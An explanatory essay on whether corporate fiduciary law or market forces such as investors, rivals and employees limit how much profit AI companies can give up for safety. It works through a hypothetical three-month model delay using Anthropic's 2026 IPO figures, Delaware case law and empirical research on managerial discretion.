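# Law or markets: what stops AI companies from giving up profit for safety

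## What restraint costs an AI company and who could stop it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes practise restraint, which means they delay, limit or forgo a profitable activity, or spend more on safety, to reduce harm to others. Restraint usually costs money, much of which would otherwise go to investors. Scholars of law and economics disagree about what keeps a company from giving up more. Some point to corporate purpose law, the rules on whose interests directors must serve. Others think those rules leave directors wide discretion, and that pressure from rivals, investors, share prices and employees who hold shares stops a company long before a judge would. The answer matters for reform because rewriting the law will do little for safety if the law is not what limits restraint.

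### A three-month delay

Suppose an AI company's board must decide whether to delay the release of a finished model. The safety team wants three more months to look for and fix any dangerous behavior, but competitors plan to release models of similar ability within weeks.

The figures that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed around its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 give a rough idea of what restraint costs. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.2 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives $16.3 billion for the first half, which leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter. If, for illustration, the withheld model would have brought in a tenth of the revenue in a quarter like that, the delay would cost about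 $1.7 billion in sales.

Few of the company's expenses would fall with those sales. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Its contracts with SpaceX's AI arm, which is also a competitor, will alone cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing capacity is running. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a Bloomberg figure of 11% for the company's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, which implies an operating profit of roughly $1.8 billion. On these assumptions, the delay would use up nearly all of that profit.

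The tenth is a guess, and the true cost could be much higher or lower. Some customers would wait and buy later, and the idle computers could do other work, which would reduce the loss, but other customers would sign with a rival and stay there. The delay would not bankrupt the company. thezvi quotes the filing's figures of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, and the IPO has since added to them. The board can therefore afford to agree to the delay, though others may not let it.

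### Who could object

Stockholders could sue. Directors owe the company and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to manage their property loyally and carefully. Under the view known as shareholder primacy, that duty means directors must ultimately serve the stockholders' financial interest. But a lawsuit over the delay would run into the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith board decisions that are free of conflicts of interest. *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that judges defer because they cannot easily tell a business strategy that failed, or has yet to pay off, from one that was never meant to be profitable. Delaware, the leading state for incorporating public companies, therefore uses two standards. Its standard of conduct requires directors to act in the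 best interests of the corporation and its stockholders at all times. Under its standard of review, judges examine the substance of a decision only at the extremes, where the risk of self-dealing is intolerable. Scholars still argue over whether a duty that courts so rarely enforce counts as law.

Stockholders also vote, and the same essay says that their votes are what enforces the duty in practice, since only stockholders elect directors. They worry about what economists call agency costs, which are the losses investors bear when managers pursue their own aims, plus the cost of controlling those managers. From an investor's point of view, a chief executive who delays a model out of conscience is spending other people's money, as is one who buys a second company jet. Managerial slack is the freedom managers have to depart from profit maximization without being stopped or removed, and *Will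 the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?* argues that little of it remains. In 1979 individuals made up about two-thirds of the shareholder base; institutions now make up more than 70%, and activist funds can recruit them to oppose managers who let the share price drift. This account fits companies with widely scattered votes better than those where founders hold most of the votes, as they do at several AI developers.

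Investors have a simpler remedy, which is to pay less for the shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected and a stated public benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to discount the stock. A lower share price doesn't force a board to act, but it makes new capital more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares. Any such discount would be hard to detect in Anthropic's case because, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the price moved between about $95 and $115 on the first day of trading.

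Funders can stop restraint more directly, especially in companies that have not yet listed. According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), investors in a venture-backed startup usually take board seats and preferred shares. As a group they often hold most of the votes, so they can influence who runs the company and what it spends. If growth disappoints, the next investors may insist on a new board before they put money in. Large companies still depend on funders. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, and lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers in a $26 billion private sale of its shares. Google and Microsoft also supply it with computing.

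Employees can resist a decision by threatening to leave. Many are paid partly in shares or options, so a decision that lowers the company's valuation also lowers their pay. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman was back within days. The episode is better evidence of how much force such a threat carries than of how staff would respond to a safety delay, because the board had accused Altman of a lack of candor and had not asked anyone to delay a model.

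Rivals can take a restrained company's customers by releasing their own models. How much the company can lose this way and still carry on depends on its rents, the profits above what is needed to keep capital in the business. Rents usually exist because competition is weak. A company with rents can spend some of them on safety and still pay its investors as much as they would earn elsewhere. Without rents, any profit it gives up pushes their return below that level. In an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink some of their guardrails as they face more competition, including from open-source Chinese models with fewer limits on what they will answer.

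### Restraint that pays and restraint that does not

Some decisions that look like sacrifices are ordinary prudence. Anthropic told prospective investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and operating results. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that people could sue it over harm its models cause. A board that delays a model to protect the company's reputation or avoid liability is serving its stockholders. Shareholder primacy permits that, and arguably demands it, and investors who understand the reason have no cause to sell. The scholars disagree only about profit sacrifice, which means giving up profit that the company does not expect to recover later.

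Most real safety decisions are partly profitable and partly a sacrifice of profit. Suppose, with invented odds, that the $1.7 billion delay gives the company three months of work that cuts the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. The accident would cost the company $50 billion in damages and lost customers, and would cost everyone else $300 billion. Removing a 2% chance of losing $50 billion is worth $1 billion to the company, so the remaining $0.7 billion of the delay is profit sacrifice. The public avoids an expected $6 billion of harm. A board that cared only about profit would refuse the delay, or perhaps agree to a shorter one, even though the full three months are worth far more in total than they cost. The gap between the company's losses and the public's tends to widen as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth and some victims will never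 manage to sue.

Nobody outside the boardroom can see these numbers, and directors have reason to keep them vague. They can describe almost any delay as an investment in customers' trust, and the business judgment rule protects them if they do. *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?* cites an Illinois case, *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, in which a controlling stockholder insisted that he was acting out of concern for the local community, and the court supplied plausible business reasons on his behalf. Talk of wider duties can also make companies seem more willing to give up profit than they are. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, pledged to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Six days later it explained that companies had to consider these groups in order to return value to shareholders,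 so the pledge covered only restraint that is profitable.

Reported earnings are also a poor measure of what restraint costs. Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that came from accounting charges on convertible notes and similar instruments, whose value rose with the company's own. A company that reports a loss can still sacrifice a lot of profit by delaying a model, because the sacrifice is the difference between the profit it expects if it releases the model and the profit it expects if it waits.

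Stockholders are also citizens, workers and customers, and some may prefer a safer world to a higher return. The *Harvard Law Review* essay uses "shareholder welfarism" for the idea that investors may themselves choose to forgo some profit. If an AI company's owners wanted the delay, the $0.7 billion would still be a profit sacrifice, but not an agency cost.

### Which limit comes first

Each of these groups will tolerate some loss of profit before it acts. The lowest limit is the binding constraint, and only relaxing that one would let the company give up more. Suppose a court would tolerate a sacrifice of 10% of profit, investors would tolerate 5%, and competition leaves room for 3%. The company can then give up at most 3%.

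| Invented situation | Court | Investors | Competition | Most the company can give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Law relaxed | 20% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Weaker competition | 10% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Weaker competition and patient investors | 10% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| The same, with the law relaxed | 20% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

At the starting point, doubling the legal limit achieves nothing. Once weaker competition and patient investors have raised the market limits to 15%, the legal limit of 10% becomes the binding one, and doubling it allows 50% more restraint. Two scholars could therefore agree on what the law allows and still disagree about whether to change it, because they hold different views of the market. A shortage of lawsuits over safety spending would also prove little, because such suits would be rare whether courts let companies sacrifice profit,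 markets stopped companies first, or directors obeyed the law.

The example simplifies the limits in at least two ways. It gives them as exact percentages, but a company that is sued only risks losing, and the effect of leaving a market depends on how long the company is away. A rival may gain little in three months but take the whole market in a year. The example also treats the limits as independent, although the law helps determine how much investors will tolerate by deciding who can vote out a board.

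The table also leaves out whether anyone in charge wants to give up profit. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But thezvi's impression is that the company's IPO filing plays down any willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that Anthropic will not slow the pace of development on its own. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, so a delay that took 1% off the share price would cost them about $1.5 billion.

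### How the main developers are organized

At the end of 2026, the leading American developers differ in legal form and in who holds the votes. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are ordinary listed corporations whose founders hold a larger share of the votes than of the economic value, enough to outvote other investors. OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The operating company, OpenAI Group, sits under the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and is still private, though its president expects it to be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Anthropic is a listed PBC. Its founders have 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now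 belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) reports that Musk holds more than 80% of SpaceX's votes. Outside stockholders in Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX therefore cannot outvote the founders. If they dislike a delay, they can sell their shares or sue.

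## The view that the law forbids open profit sacrifice

A stockholder who sued over the three-month delay would have to show that the directors had a duty to decide differently. Leo Strine argues in *Our Continuing Struggle with the Idea that For-Profit Corporations Seek Profit* that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have such a duty. He wrote the essay in 2012, when he headed the Court of Chancery, which tries Delaware's corporate cases, and he later became the state's chief justice. He says the duty of loyalty requires directors to follow a good-faith strategy to maximize profits for the stockholders. They can choose the strategy and its time frame, so they may raise wages or give to charity if they expect stockholders to gain in the end. They may not pursue the welfare of workers or the public as an end in itself at stockholders' expense.

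Two law professors agree that the law forbids openly sacrificing profit. Stephen Bainbridge, in *Making Sense of the Business Roundtable's Reversal on Corporate Purpose*, calls the law quite clear. David Yosifon of Santa Clara University argues that Delaware's judges have stated the rule plainly in opinions and speeches, and that scholars who find it ambiguous have misread the most important rule in their field.

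### Why stockholders come first

Much of the argument rests on who holds power inside a corporation. Only stockholders elect directors, and only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duties. Strine concludes that directors are therefore supposed to advance stockholders' interests within the limits of the law. In return, according to Hamermesh and Strine (2017) in *Fiduciary Principles and Delaware Corporation Law*, Delaware lets directors experiment, take risks and make mistakes, as long as what is good for the directors is also good for the stockholders who elect them. On this view, a board that openly works for somebody else gives up its claim to that freedom.

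Bainbridge also argues that a duty to stockholders keeps directors accountable. He imagines a board deciding whether to close an obsolete factory. Closing it would hurt the workers and the town but help stockholders, creditors and the workers at a newer factory, and neither side can gain except at the other's expense. Directors with a duty to stockholders would have to close the factory, but directors who had to balance everyone's interests could defend either choice, so nobody could hold them to account. Similarly, a board that had to balance customers' demand for the AI model now against the public's demand for safety could justify almost any release date.

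Strine does not think profit-seeking companies look after the public well. His essay opens with the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, and he argues that BP was always likely to take too little care because it would collect the profits from aggressive drilling while others bore much of the risk. He worries that people who expect companies to restrain themselves will neglect regulation, which he considers the public's real protection. His reading of the law therefore gives little support to companies that want governments to leave safety to them.

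### From Ford to Meta

The most famous authority is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends although his company had plenty of cash. He said stockholders should be content with what they were getting, and that he wanted to employ more men and sell cars more cheaply. The Dodge brothers, who held a tenth of the shares and were making cars of their own, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and that directors may choose how to pursue that purpose but may not change it. It ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. Strine thinks Ford lost because he admitted he was putting others ahead of stockholders. Judges who defer to directors assume that the directors are trying to benefit stockholders.

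But the court refused the Dodges' request for an order to stop Ford from building a huge new plant, because it did not think judges were competent to second-guess plans for expansion. Ford had defended the plant in the same philanthropic terms as the dividend cut, so admitting his motives defeated only part of his program.

Mark Roe of Harvard Law School doubts that the program was philanthropic and reads the case as a fight over monopoly profits. Ford dominated the market for cheap cars, and to keep that position he needed cash for the plant and high wages for his assembly-line workers. Saying so in court would have angered the workers and customers whose goodwill the plan required. If Roe is right, the leading case on profit sacrifice may have involved very little sacrifice. His reading also explains why there were profits to fight over, since only a company with large rents can offer its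 workers and customers so much and still have millions left for its owners to claim.

The Delaware case closest to Ford's is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The two men who controlled the classified-ads site Craigslist had adopted a plan that would dilute eBay's minority stake if eBay bought more shares. They told the court they wanted to protect the site's community-minded culture. Chancellor William Chandler ruled that directors of a for-profit Delaware corporation cannot use such a plan to defend a strategy of openly declining to maximize stockholders' wealth.

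In both cases a competitor with a minority stake sued people who controlled the votes. Several AI developers could face a similar plaintiff, because their founders control the votes and rivals own some of the shares. The legal duty may matter more where stockholders cannot vote a founder out.

Some scholars dismiss what these courts wrote about corporate purpose as dicta, remarks that were not needed to decide the cases and so do not bind later courts. Bainbridge replies that the defendants lost because they had disavowed the stockholders' interests. He also shows that a 1919 legal commentary treated *Dodge* as a restatement of settled law. Earlier courts had reasoned similarly. In 1896 a New York court let the piano maker Steinway pay toward a church, school, library and baths for its workers, partly because the spending benefited the company's property. In 1892 an Illinois court ruled that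 a bank could not donate money to keep a manufacturer in town. This history supports Bainbridge's account of what lawyers believed at the time, although he concedes that most early writing on *Dodge* was about dividends.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster (2024) dismissed a suit by James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder. McRitchie alleged that Meta had raised its profits by tolerating damage to teenagers' mental health and to public debate. According to his complaint, Meta spent $44 billion on buying back its shares in 2021, while the board cited safety spending of $5 billion. He pointed out that institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares and that such investors hold stakes across the whole economy. He alleged that the damage cost Meta's stockholders more on their other investments than they gained on Meta, and argued that directors who owe a duty to stockholders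 must take those losses into account.

Laster held that directors owe their duty to stockholders as investors in that one company, and must seek to maximize its value over the long term. Directors can and should consider harm to society when it affects that value, since a company that becomes a pariah will not prosper for long. But he thought state corporate law was a poor tool for dealing with harm to outsiders as such, and left that to regulation. He noted that directors cannot loyally break the law, even when doing so would be profitable.

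The ruling matters for AI because a serious accident would hurt investors through many of their holdings at once. In the hypothetical delay, some of the $300 billion in harm to others would fall on companies in the same investors' portfolios. Under Laster's reasoning, the board cannot treat those losses in themselves as a reason for delay. But he decided only that directors have no duty to weigh them. A case against a board that had chosen restraint would test the rule more directly than McRitchie's, which asked Laster to force restraint on an unwilling board.

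A company can also change the rule for itself. Laster notes that Delaware lets a corporation tailor its directors' duties in its charter. PBCs such as Anthropic and OpenAI have a balancing duty instead. The argument therefore applies most directly to developers that are ordinary corporations.

### How a rule that courts rarely apply could still bind

Bainbridge admits that courts hardly ever rule on the merits of a decision like the factory closing, because the business judgment rule nearly always ends the case first. He compares the rule to the hard shell of a lollipop and the duty to its chewy center, which is still there even though the shell keeps people from reaching it. The comparison shows that a duty can exist without enforcement, but anyone who claims that the duty also affects behavior has to explain how it does so without court rulings.

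Any stockholder can try to sue directors for breach of duty if the board spends too much on safety, but members of the public cannot do so if it spends too little without breaking the law, because the directors owe them no duty. A stockholder can also sue for more restraint, as McRitchie did, but he lost at the first stage. A director who wants to stay out of court therefore has a reason to favor profit, even if the risk of losing a case is small.

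The rule reaches boards through their lawyers. The defendants in *Dodge* and *eBay* lost because of their own statements, so lawyers will naturally advise a board to record a business reason before it does anything costly. Bainbridge quotes Jena Martin, who thinks that a determined Delaware corporation could even put other groups ahead of shareholders if it framed the strategy as benefiting shareholders. Often the lawyers' advice will change only the wording of the minutes. But somebody also has to explain what a delay for safety is worth to the company, and a safety team that can speak only of harm to the public may lose that argument. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, because companies keep their lawyers' advice confidential.

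The duty becomes much stricter when a company is up for sale. In 1986 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Revlon, the cosmetics company, who had favored a bidder that promised to support the value of notes the company had issued. A company that plans to stay in business may treat its lenders well because it will want to borrow again. Revlon's stockholders were about to be bought out for cash, so they had nothing to gain from the lenders' goodwill, and the directors had to get them the best price. Suppose an AI developer receives two cash offers for the whole company, one of $100 billion and one of $95 billion from a buyer that promises to keep testing models for longer. Its directors could not take the lower offer for the sake of public safety. Bainbridge quotes an estimate that the Revlon rule governs most friendly deals for Delaware public companies. The rule matters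 less for the largest developers, whose founders can refuse to sell, than for smaller ones that a rival might buy.

The rule may also shape what directors think their job is, but the evidence is mixed. Bainbridge cites a 1999 survey in which American directors generally said they ran their companies for the benefit of shareholders. In a 2019 survey, more than three-quarters of directors did not consider shareholders' interests significantly more important than those of other groups. The basic duty had not changed between the surveys, so directors' views evidently have other sources too. Companies' formal documents have changed less. Bainbridge also cites Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who looked at 20 companies whose chief executives had signed the Business Roundtable's pledge to serve all stakeholders and found that none had amended its governance guidelines to match.

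Strine himself puts more weight on votes and share prices than on lawsuits. He calls the stock market the main system of accountability for public companies, and he doubts that directors allowed to consider other interests could do so at stockholders' expense while investors still held the votes. His account leaves open whether the legal duty or investors would first stop a company from giving up profit.

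### What a business reason can cover

Critics of this view point out that a director who cites long-run value almost never loses in court. Courts ask only for a plausible link between the decision and the company's interests, and over a long enough period nearly any decision has one. Chandler wrote in *eBay* itself that he would not question a rational judgment that higher pay or a particular corporate culture would ultimately benefit stockholders. Einer Elhauge, also of Harvard, concludes that directors have legal discretion to sacrifice profit. Jeffrey Lipshaw, the law professor whom Bainbridge is answering, thinks that boards rarely face a stark choice between stockholders and others.

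Defenders of the rule can answer that having to find a business reason is itself a limit. The reason must be sincere, because the duty of loyalty includes a duty of good faith, which Laster describes as requiring directors to subjectively try to maximize the firm's value for its stockholders. A board that invents a reason breaches its duty even if nobody can prove it. Directors who take the law seriously will not do that, and those who would must keep their real motives out of emails, minutes and speeches. So if an AI company is an ordinary corporation, its chief executive cannot safely promise the public, or a rival considering a similar pause, that it will accept a lasting loss for safety.

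The three-month delay, which costs $1.7 billion and removes a 2% chance of an accident, shows how much discretion this leaves the board. If the board recorded in its minutes that a serious accident would destroy customers' trust and that it considered the delay a sound investment, a court would almost certainly dismiss the suit. The delay would pay for itself if an accident cost the company $85 billion instead of $50 billion, and no judge could say with confidence that the higher figure was wrong.

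Suppose the directors record in the minutes that the delay will cost the company $0.7 billion more than it is worth, and that they accept the loss to protect the public. They have made the same kind of confession as Ford. A judge could hardly order the model's release in time, since the three-month delay would end before the case did. But a stockholder could sue on the company's behalf to make the directors repay the $0.7 billion. Delaware companies can exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, and Strine treats the pursuit of stockholders' profit as part of the duty of loyalty.

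The defenders' reply is stronger when the sacrifice is larger. Suppose rivals would permanently take customers during the three months, so the delay would cost the company $5 billion. The delay would still benefit society overall, because it would prevent $7 billion in expected losses, $6 billion of them to the public. But to justify it as an investment, the board would have to believe that an accident would cost the company $250 billion, five times the original estimate. Directors who did not believe that could approve the delay only by misstating their reasons or admitting the sacrifice.

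## The view that the law leaves managers room to sacrifice profit

Directors who could not honestly call a $5 billion delay a good investment would need legal permission to lose money for the public's benefit. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, argues that the law already gives them this permission, up to a point. His example is a timber company that could legally make more money by clear-cutting its land. The managers decline because most people think clear-cutting is irresponsible, and they admit that the standing forest will never make up the lost profit. Elhauge thinks the law allows this, and that even a legal system designed only to enrich stockholders would have to leave managers free to do much the same thing.

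### How protecting honest mistakes protects sacrifice

Elhauge begins by arguing that judges can tell little about a business decision. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a stockholder wanted the Chicago Cubs to install lights for night baseball, and his evidence was about as strong as such a plaintiff could hope for. Every other team had installed lights to raise revenue. The Cubs drew better crowds on the road, where they played at night. They drew fewer people than the Chicago White Sox on weekdays, when the White Sox played at night, but the same number on weekends, when both teams played by day. The owner had allegedly admitted that he did not care whether lights would make money. The court still dismissed the case, saying the decision was beyond its jurisdiction and ability. Elhauge thinks the court was right to be modest, because even if the lights would have paid for themselves, a judge would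 still have to work out whether the money would have earned more if spent on another relief pitcher.

A court that excuses managers' honest mistakes for this reason will also excuse their deliberate sacrifices of profit. Managers can defend renting a luxury box at a stadium by saying that it pleases clients, and they can just as easily defend a gift to a local charity by saying that it builds goodwill.

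Stricter courts could prevent some of managers' waste, perks and good works, but the strictness would also cost stockholders money. Suppose, with invented figures, that these take 4% of profit when courts defer to managers. Tougher review might recover half of that but lose 3% to lawsuits, judges' errors and directors' timid decisions, leaving stockholders 1% worse off. An investor who wanted only money would choose the lenient rule and put up with the good works. Elhauge does not measure these costs, but he points out that companies have not tried to write an enforceable duty to maximize profit into their charters. Ninety percent have instead removed managers' liability for carelessness.

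Some sacrifices have also paid for themselves in advance. For example, researchers might accept lower salaries at an AI company because they expect it to hold back a dangerous model. A judge who looked only at future profits would call the delay a pure loss, even though the company had already saved money on salaries. It could not have saved that money if the law compelled it to release every profitable model. Nobody writes such understandings down, so no court could reliably tell a real one from an excuse.

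Elhauge calls this discretion latent, because managers who use it can always claim to be seeking profit in the long run. He believes they also have a patent discretion to sacrifice profit openly, and he cites statutes and cases to support this. Every state lets corporations make charitable donations, and thirty have constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, communities and others besides stockholders. Delaware has no such statute, but its Supreme Court upheld a $50 million gift by Occidental for a museum because the amount was reasonable for a company of that size. Elhauge even counts *Dodge v. Ford* as support, because a business that exists "primarily" for its stockholders' profit can have secondary aims. He suspects the court ordered the dividend because Ford was trying to push down the share price and buy the Dodges out cheaply.

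Later developments have weakened the case for patent discretion more than the case for latent discretion. In 2005 Elhauge wrote that no court seemed ever to have stopped managers from sacrificing profit in the public interest. Chandler's ruling in *eBay* five years later weakened that claim. Elhauge also relies on courts ignoring managers' motives, as the Illinois judges did in *Shlensky*, but in Laster's account of good faith in Delaware, motive is part of the duty.

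Elhauge also thinks the discretion has limits. He suggests that managers go too far if they clearly reduce profits by more than 10%, the share of income that devout people traditionally gave to their religious communities. Anthropic's estimated operating profit of $1.8 billion a quarter comes to about $7.2 billion a year, so its limit would be about $0.72 billion. The three-month delay sacrifices $0.7 billion, just within that limit, but the costlier version sacrifices $4 billion and would exceed it. The standard is harder to apply to a developer that has no profits.

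### A duty that nobody enforces

The late Lynn Stout, a corporate law professor, reached a similar conclusion. *The Dumbest Business Idea Ever: The Myth of Maximizing Shareholder Value* (Stout 2013) says that stockholders own shares, which are contracts that give them limited rights, while the company owns itself and its profits. Its board may pay out those profits as dividends or spend them on wages, research or charity. Because the business judgment rule protects directors who do not enrich themselves, managers have "no enforceable legal duty" to maximize shareholder value. Stout regards shareholder primacy as a policy that managers choose and could change.

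Managers' room to sacrifice profit depends largely on whether courts would enforce a duty to maximize it. Bainbridge and Strine accept that courts rarely second-guess a board. In *Does Greater Managerial Freedom to Sacrifice Profits Lead to Higher Social Welfare?*, a published comment on Elhauge's argument, Donohue agrees, writing that a well-advised manager can protect virtually any decision by using the right words. The current legal dispute is about directors who refuse to use those words. Stout thinks stockholders are likely to win damages only from directors who were, in effect, stealing. On Strine's view of loyalty, a director who admitted sacrificing profit could be liable without having taken any money. After *eBay*, Strine's view looks like the safer guide for a Delaware board.

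### What managers feel and stockholders do not

Elhauge expects managers who are allowed to sacrifice profit to improve on what regulation achieves alone, because governments act slowly and rules strict enough to stop every harmful act would stop many useful ones. Laws also differ between countries. Slavery was still legal in Sudan in 1920, but he presumes that no court would have required an American corporation to practise it there simply because it was profitable.

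Where the law sets no rule, shame and conscience still restrain people who run their own businesses. Stockholders in a large company escape most of that pressure. Few people know who they are, they know little about what the company does, and each has too few votes to make finding out worthwhile. But managers are exposed to it, because they see the results of their decisions and meet the protesters outside their offices. Elhauge argues that if courts enforced a strict duty to maximize profit, they would override this pressure and give control to whichever stockholder cared least about right and wrong, since any stockholder could sue.

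Elhauge's reasoning fits AI in one respect, because developers can discover a danger in their own models before regulators do. But he assumes that social norms improve managers' decisions on the whole. An AI executive hears from worried researchers, and also from customers who want the next model, politicians who want their country to stay ahead, and peers who admire whoever releases first. If the researchers have less influence than the others, social pressure will lead the executive to release sooner.

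### Where the room comes from

Even if courts defer to a board's decision to give up profit, the company still needs the money and time to carry it out. Those come from managerial slack, which depends on who owns the company and what it earns.

Managers have this room partly because ownership is scattered. A small stockholder who monitored them would bear the whole cost and get only a small share of the benefit, so most don't. Elhauge expects stockholders to notice a fall in total profit, but not to find out which decision caused it. Spare cash also gives managers room, because they can fund their plans without asking an investor to approve them. Elhauge cites research showing that companies paid for 90% of their capital spending out of internal funds. The leading AI developers depend more on outside money, since even one with reserves as large as Anthropic's has equally large computing bills.

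Founder control protects managers from being voted out, and it can also let the person who decides on a sacrifice pay only a small part of it. The Cubs' owner held 80% of the shares, so if lights would have earned the club $1 million, going without them cost him $800,000. Anthropic's founders own about 10% of their company, so a $0.7 billion sacrifice would cost them $70 million and everyone else $630 million. This is the usual problem of agency costs. A founder with many votes and few shares bears little of the loss, whether he gives up profit for reasons of conscience or for anything else he wants.

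Managers need rents, or profits above the competitive level, to fund any sacrifice of profit, as Roe's reading of the Ford case suggests. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2009) studied companies after states made hostile takeovers harder. Operating performance fell significantly in industries with weak competition, but they found no significant effect in competitive ones. So even a founder who cannot be outvoted may have little profit to give up if competition has eliminated the company's rents.

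### What managers did when nobody could buy them out

Elhauge thinks the takeover laws that Giroud and Mueller studied were justified partly because they let managers keep following social norms. A bidder who offers far more than the market price shows that the managers' current policy is costing stockholders money, and he can end that policy by replacing them. The laws also let economists see what managers do with the extra freedom.

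*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) studied the strictest of these anti-takeover laws, which thirty states passed between 1985 and 1991. The laws stopped a hostile buyer from merging with its target or selling the target's assets for three to five years unless the target's board had agreed beforehand. Buyers had often relied on such sales to finance their bids. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. The study could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware corporation and the other by a California corporation, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware corporation's managers had new protection from takeovers.

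In the protected companies, production workers' wages rose by about 1% and white-collar wages by about 4%. Managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, so the companies did not grow or shrink. Productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1%. *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, found in company-level data that wages rose by 1 to 2%, or about $500 a year.

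These results support Elhauge's claim that managers use slack to benefit people other than stockholders, and they count against the idea that managers always use it to build empires. But those who benefited were the managers' own employees, especially white-collar staff, and the researchers suspect that the managers wanted a quiet life. An AI executive who wanted the same might avoid a risky release to escape blame, but would be less likely to insist on a delay that meant months of argument with investors and staff.

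A change in tax law tests more directly whether managers do good at stockholders' expense. In 2003 the United States cut the top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%. *Private Benefits and Corporate Investment and Financing Decisions* explains that this made it more expensive for managers to spend company money on themselves. For example, an executive who owns 5% of a company might choose between paying out $100 million in dividends and spending it on a favorite cause. Her share of the dividend would be $5 million, of which she would have kept $3.25 million before the tax cut and $4.25 million after it, so the cause now costs her $1 million more.

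Cheng, Hong and Shue (2023), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, expected the tax cut to matter most where insiders held moderate stakes, because executives with very few shares would hardly notice it and those with a great many already bore much of the cost of their generosity. As they predicted, companies with moderate insider ownership saw larger falls in their social responsibility ratings and larger rises in their market value than other companies. Their results from close votes on stockholders' governance proposals also fitted the theory that some corporate social responsibility is an agency cost.

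Their finding concerns the last dollar companies spent on responsibility, and they describe the earlier evidence as mixed. The rise in value is hard to interpret because the tax cut discouraged spending on company jets as well as on good causes, so some of the gain may have come from reducing ordinary waste. Responsibility ratings are also a rough guide to how much harm a company prevents.

Charitable giving is easier to observe. *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy* (Masulis and Reza, 2014) examines donations by Fortune 500 companies from 1997 to 2006 and concludes that giving served chief executives' interests and probably reduced the companies' value. The published version (Masulis and Reza, 2015) reports that companies gave more when their chief executives had personal charitable preferences, and less when the executives held more shares or governance was stronger. Investors also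 valued a company's cash less as its giving rose, presumably because they expected to receive less of it. A working version of the paper adds that chief executives used company donations to support charities they were affiliated with and to strengthen their ties to independent directors.

The donations may still have done some good, even when they went to a museum the chief executive liked. But the pattern suggests that chief executives use their discretion to fund causes they already favor. This usually does stockholders little harm because donations are small, at 1.0 to 1.3% of corporate income by Elhauge's estimate. Studies of corporate charity offer little evidence about a board that gives up several billion dollars for safety, because that sacrifice would be so much larger.

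### What AI executives would have to want

The comments on Elhauge's argument focus on the difference between having discretion and using it well. Roe, in *On Sacrificing Profits in the Public Interest*, restates the hopeful premise that regulators are not omniscient and companies could serve the public by voluntarily filling the gaps in regulation. Donohue asks in a title whether more freedom for managers would make society better off. Bebchuk and Tallarita have argued that it would not. In their view, corporate leaders have little incentive to help other groups beyond what serves stockholders, and a mandate to weigh everybody's interests would mainly make those leaders less accountable. An AI company's managers could use their freedom to fund bigger data centers, earlier releases or a founder's pet project, as Meta did when it spent heavily on the metaverse.

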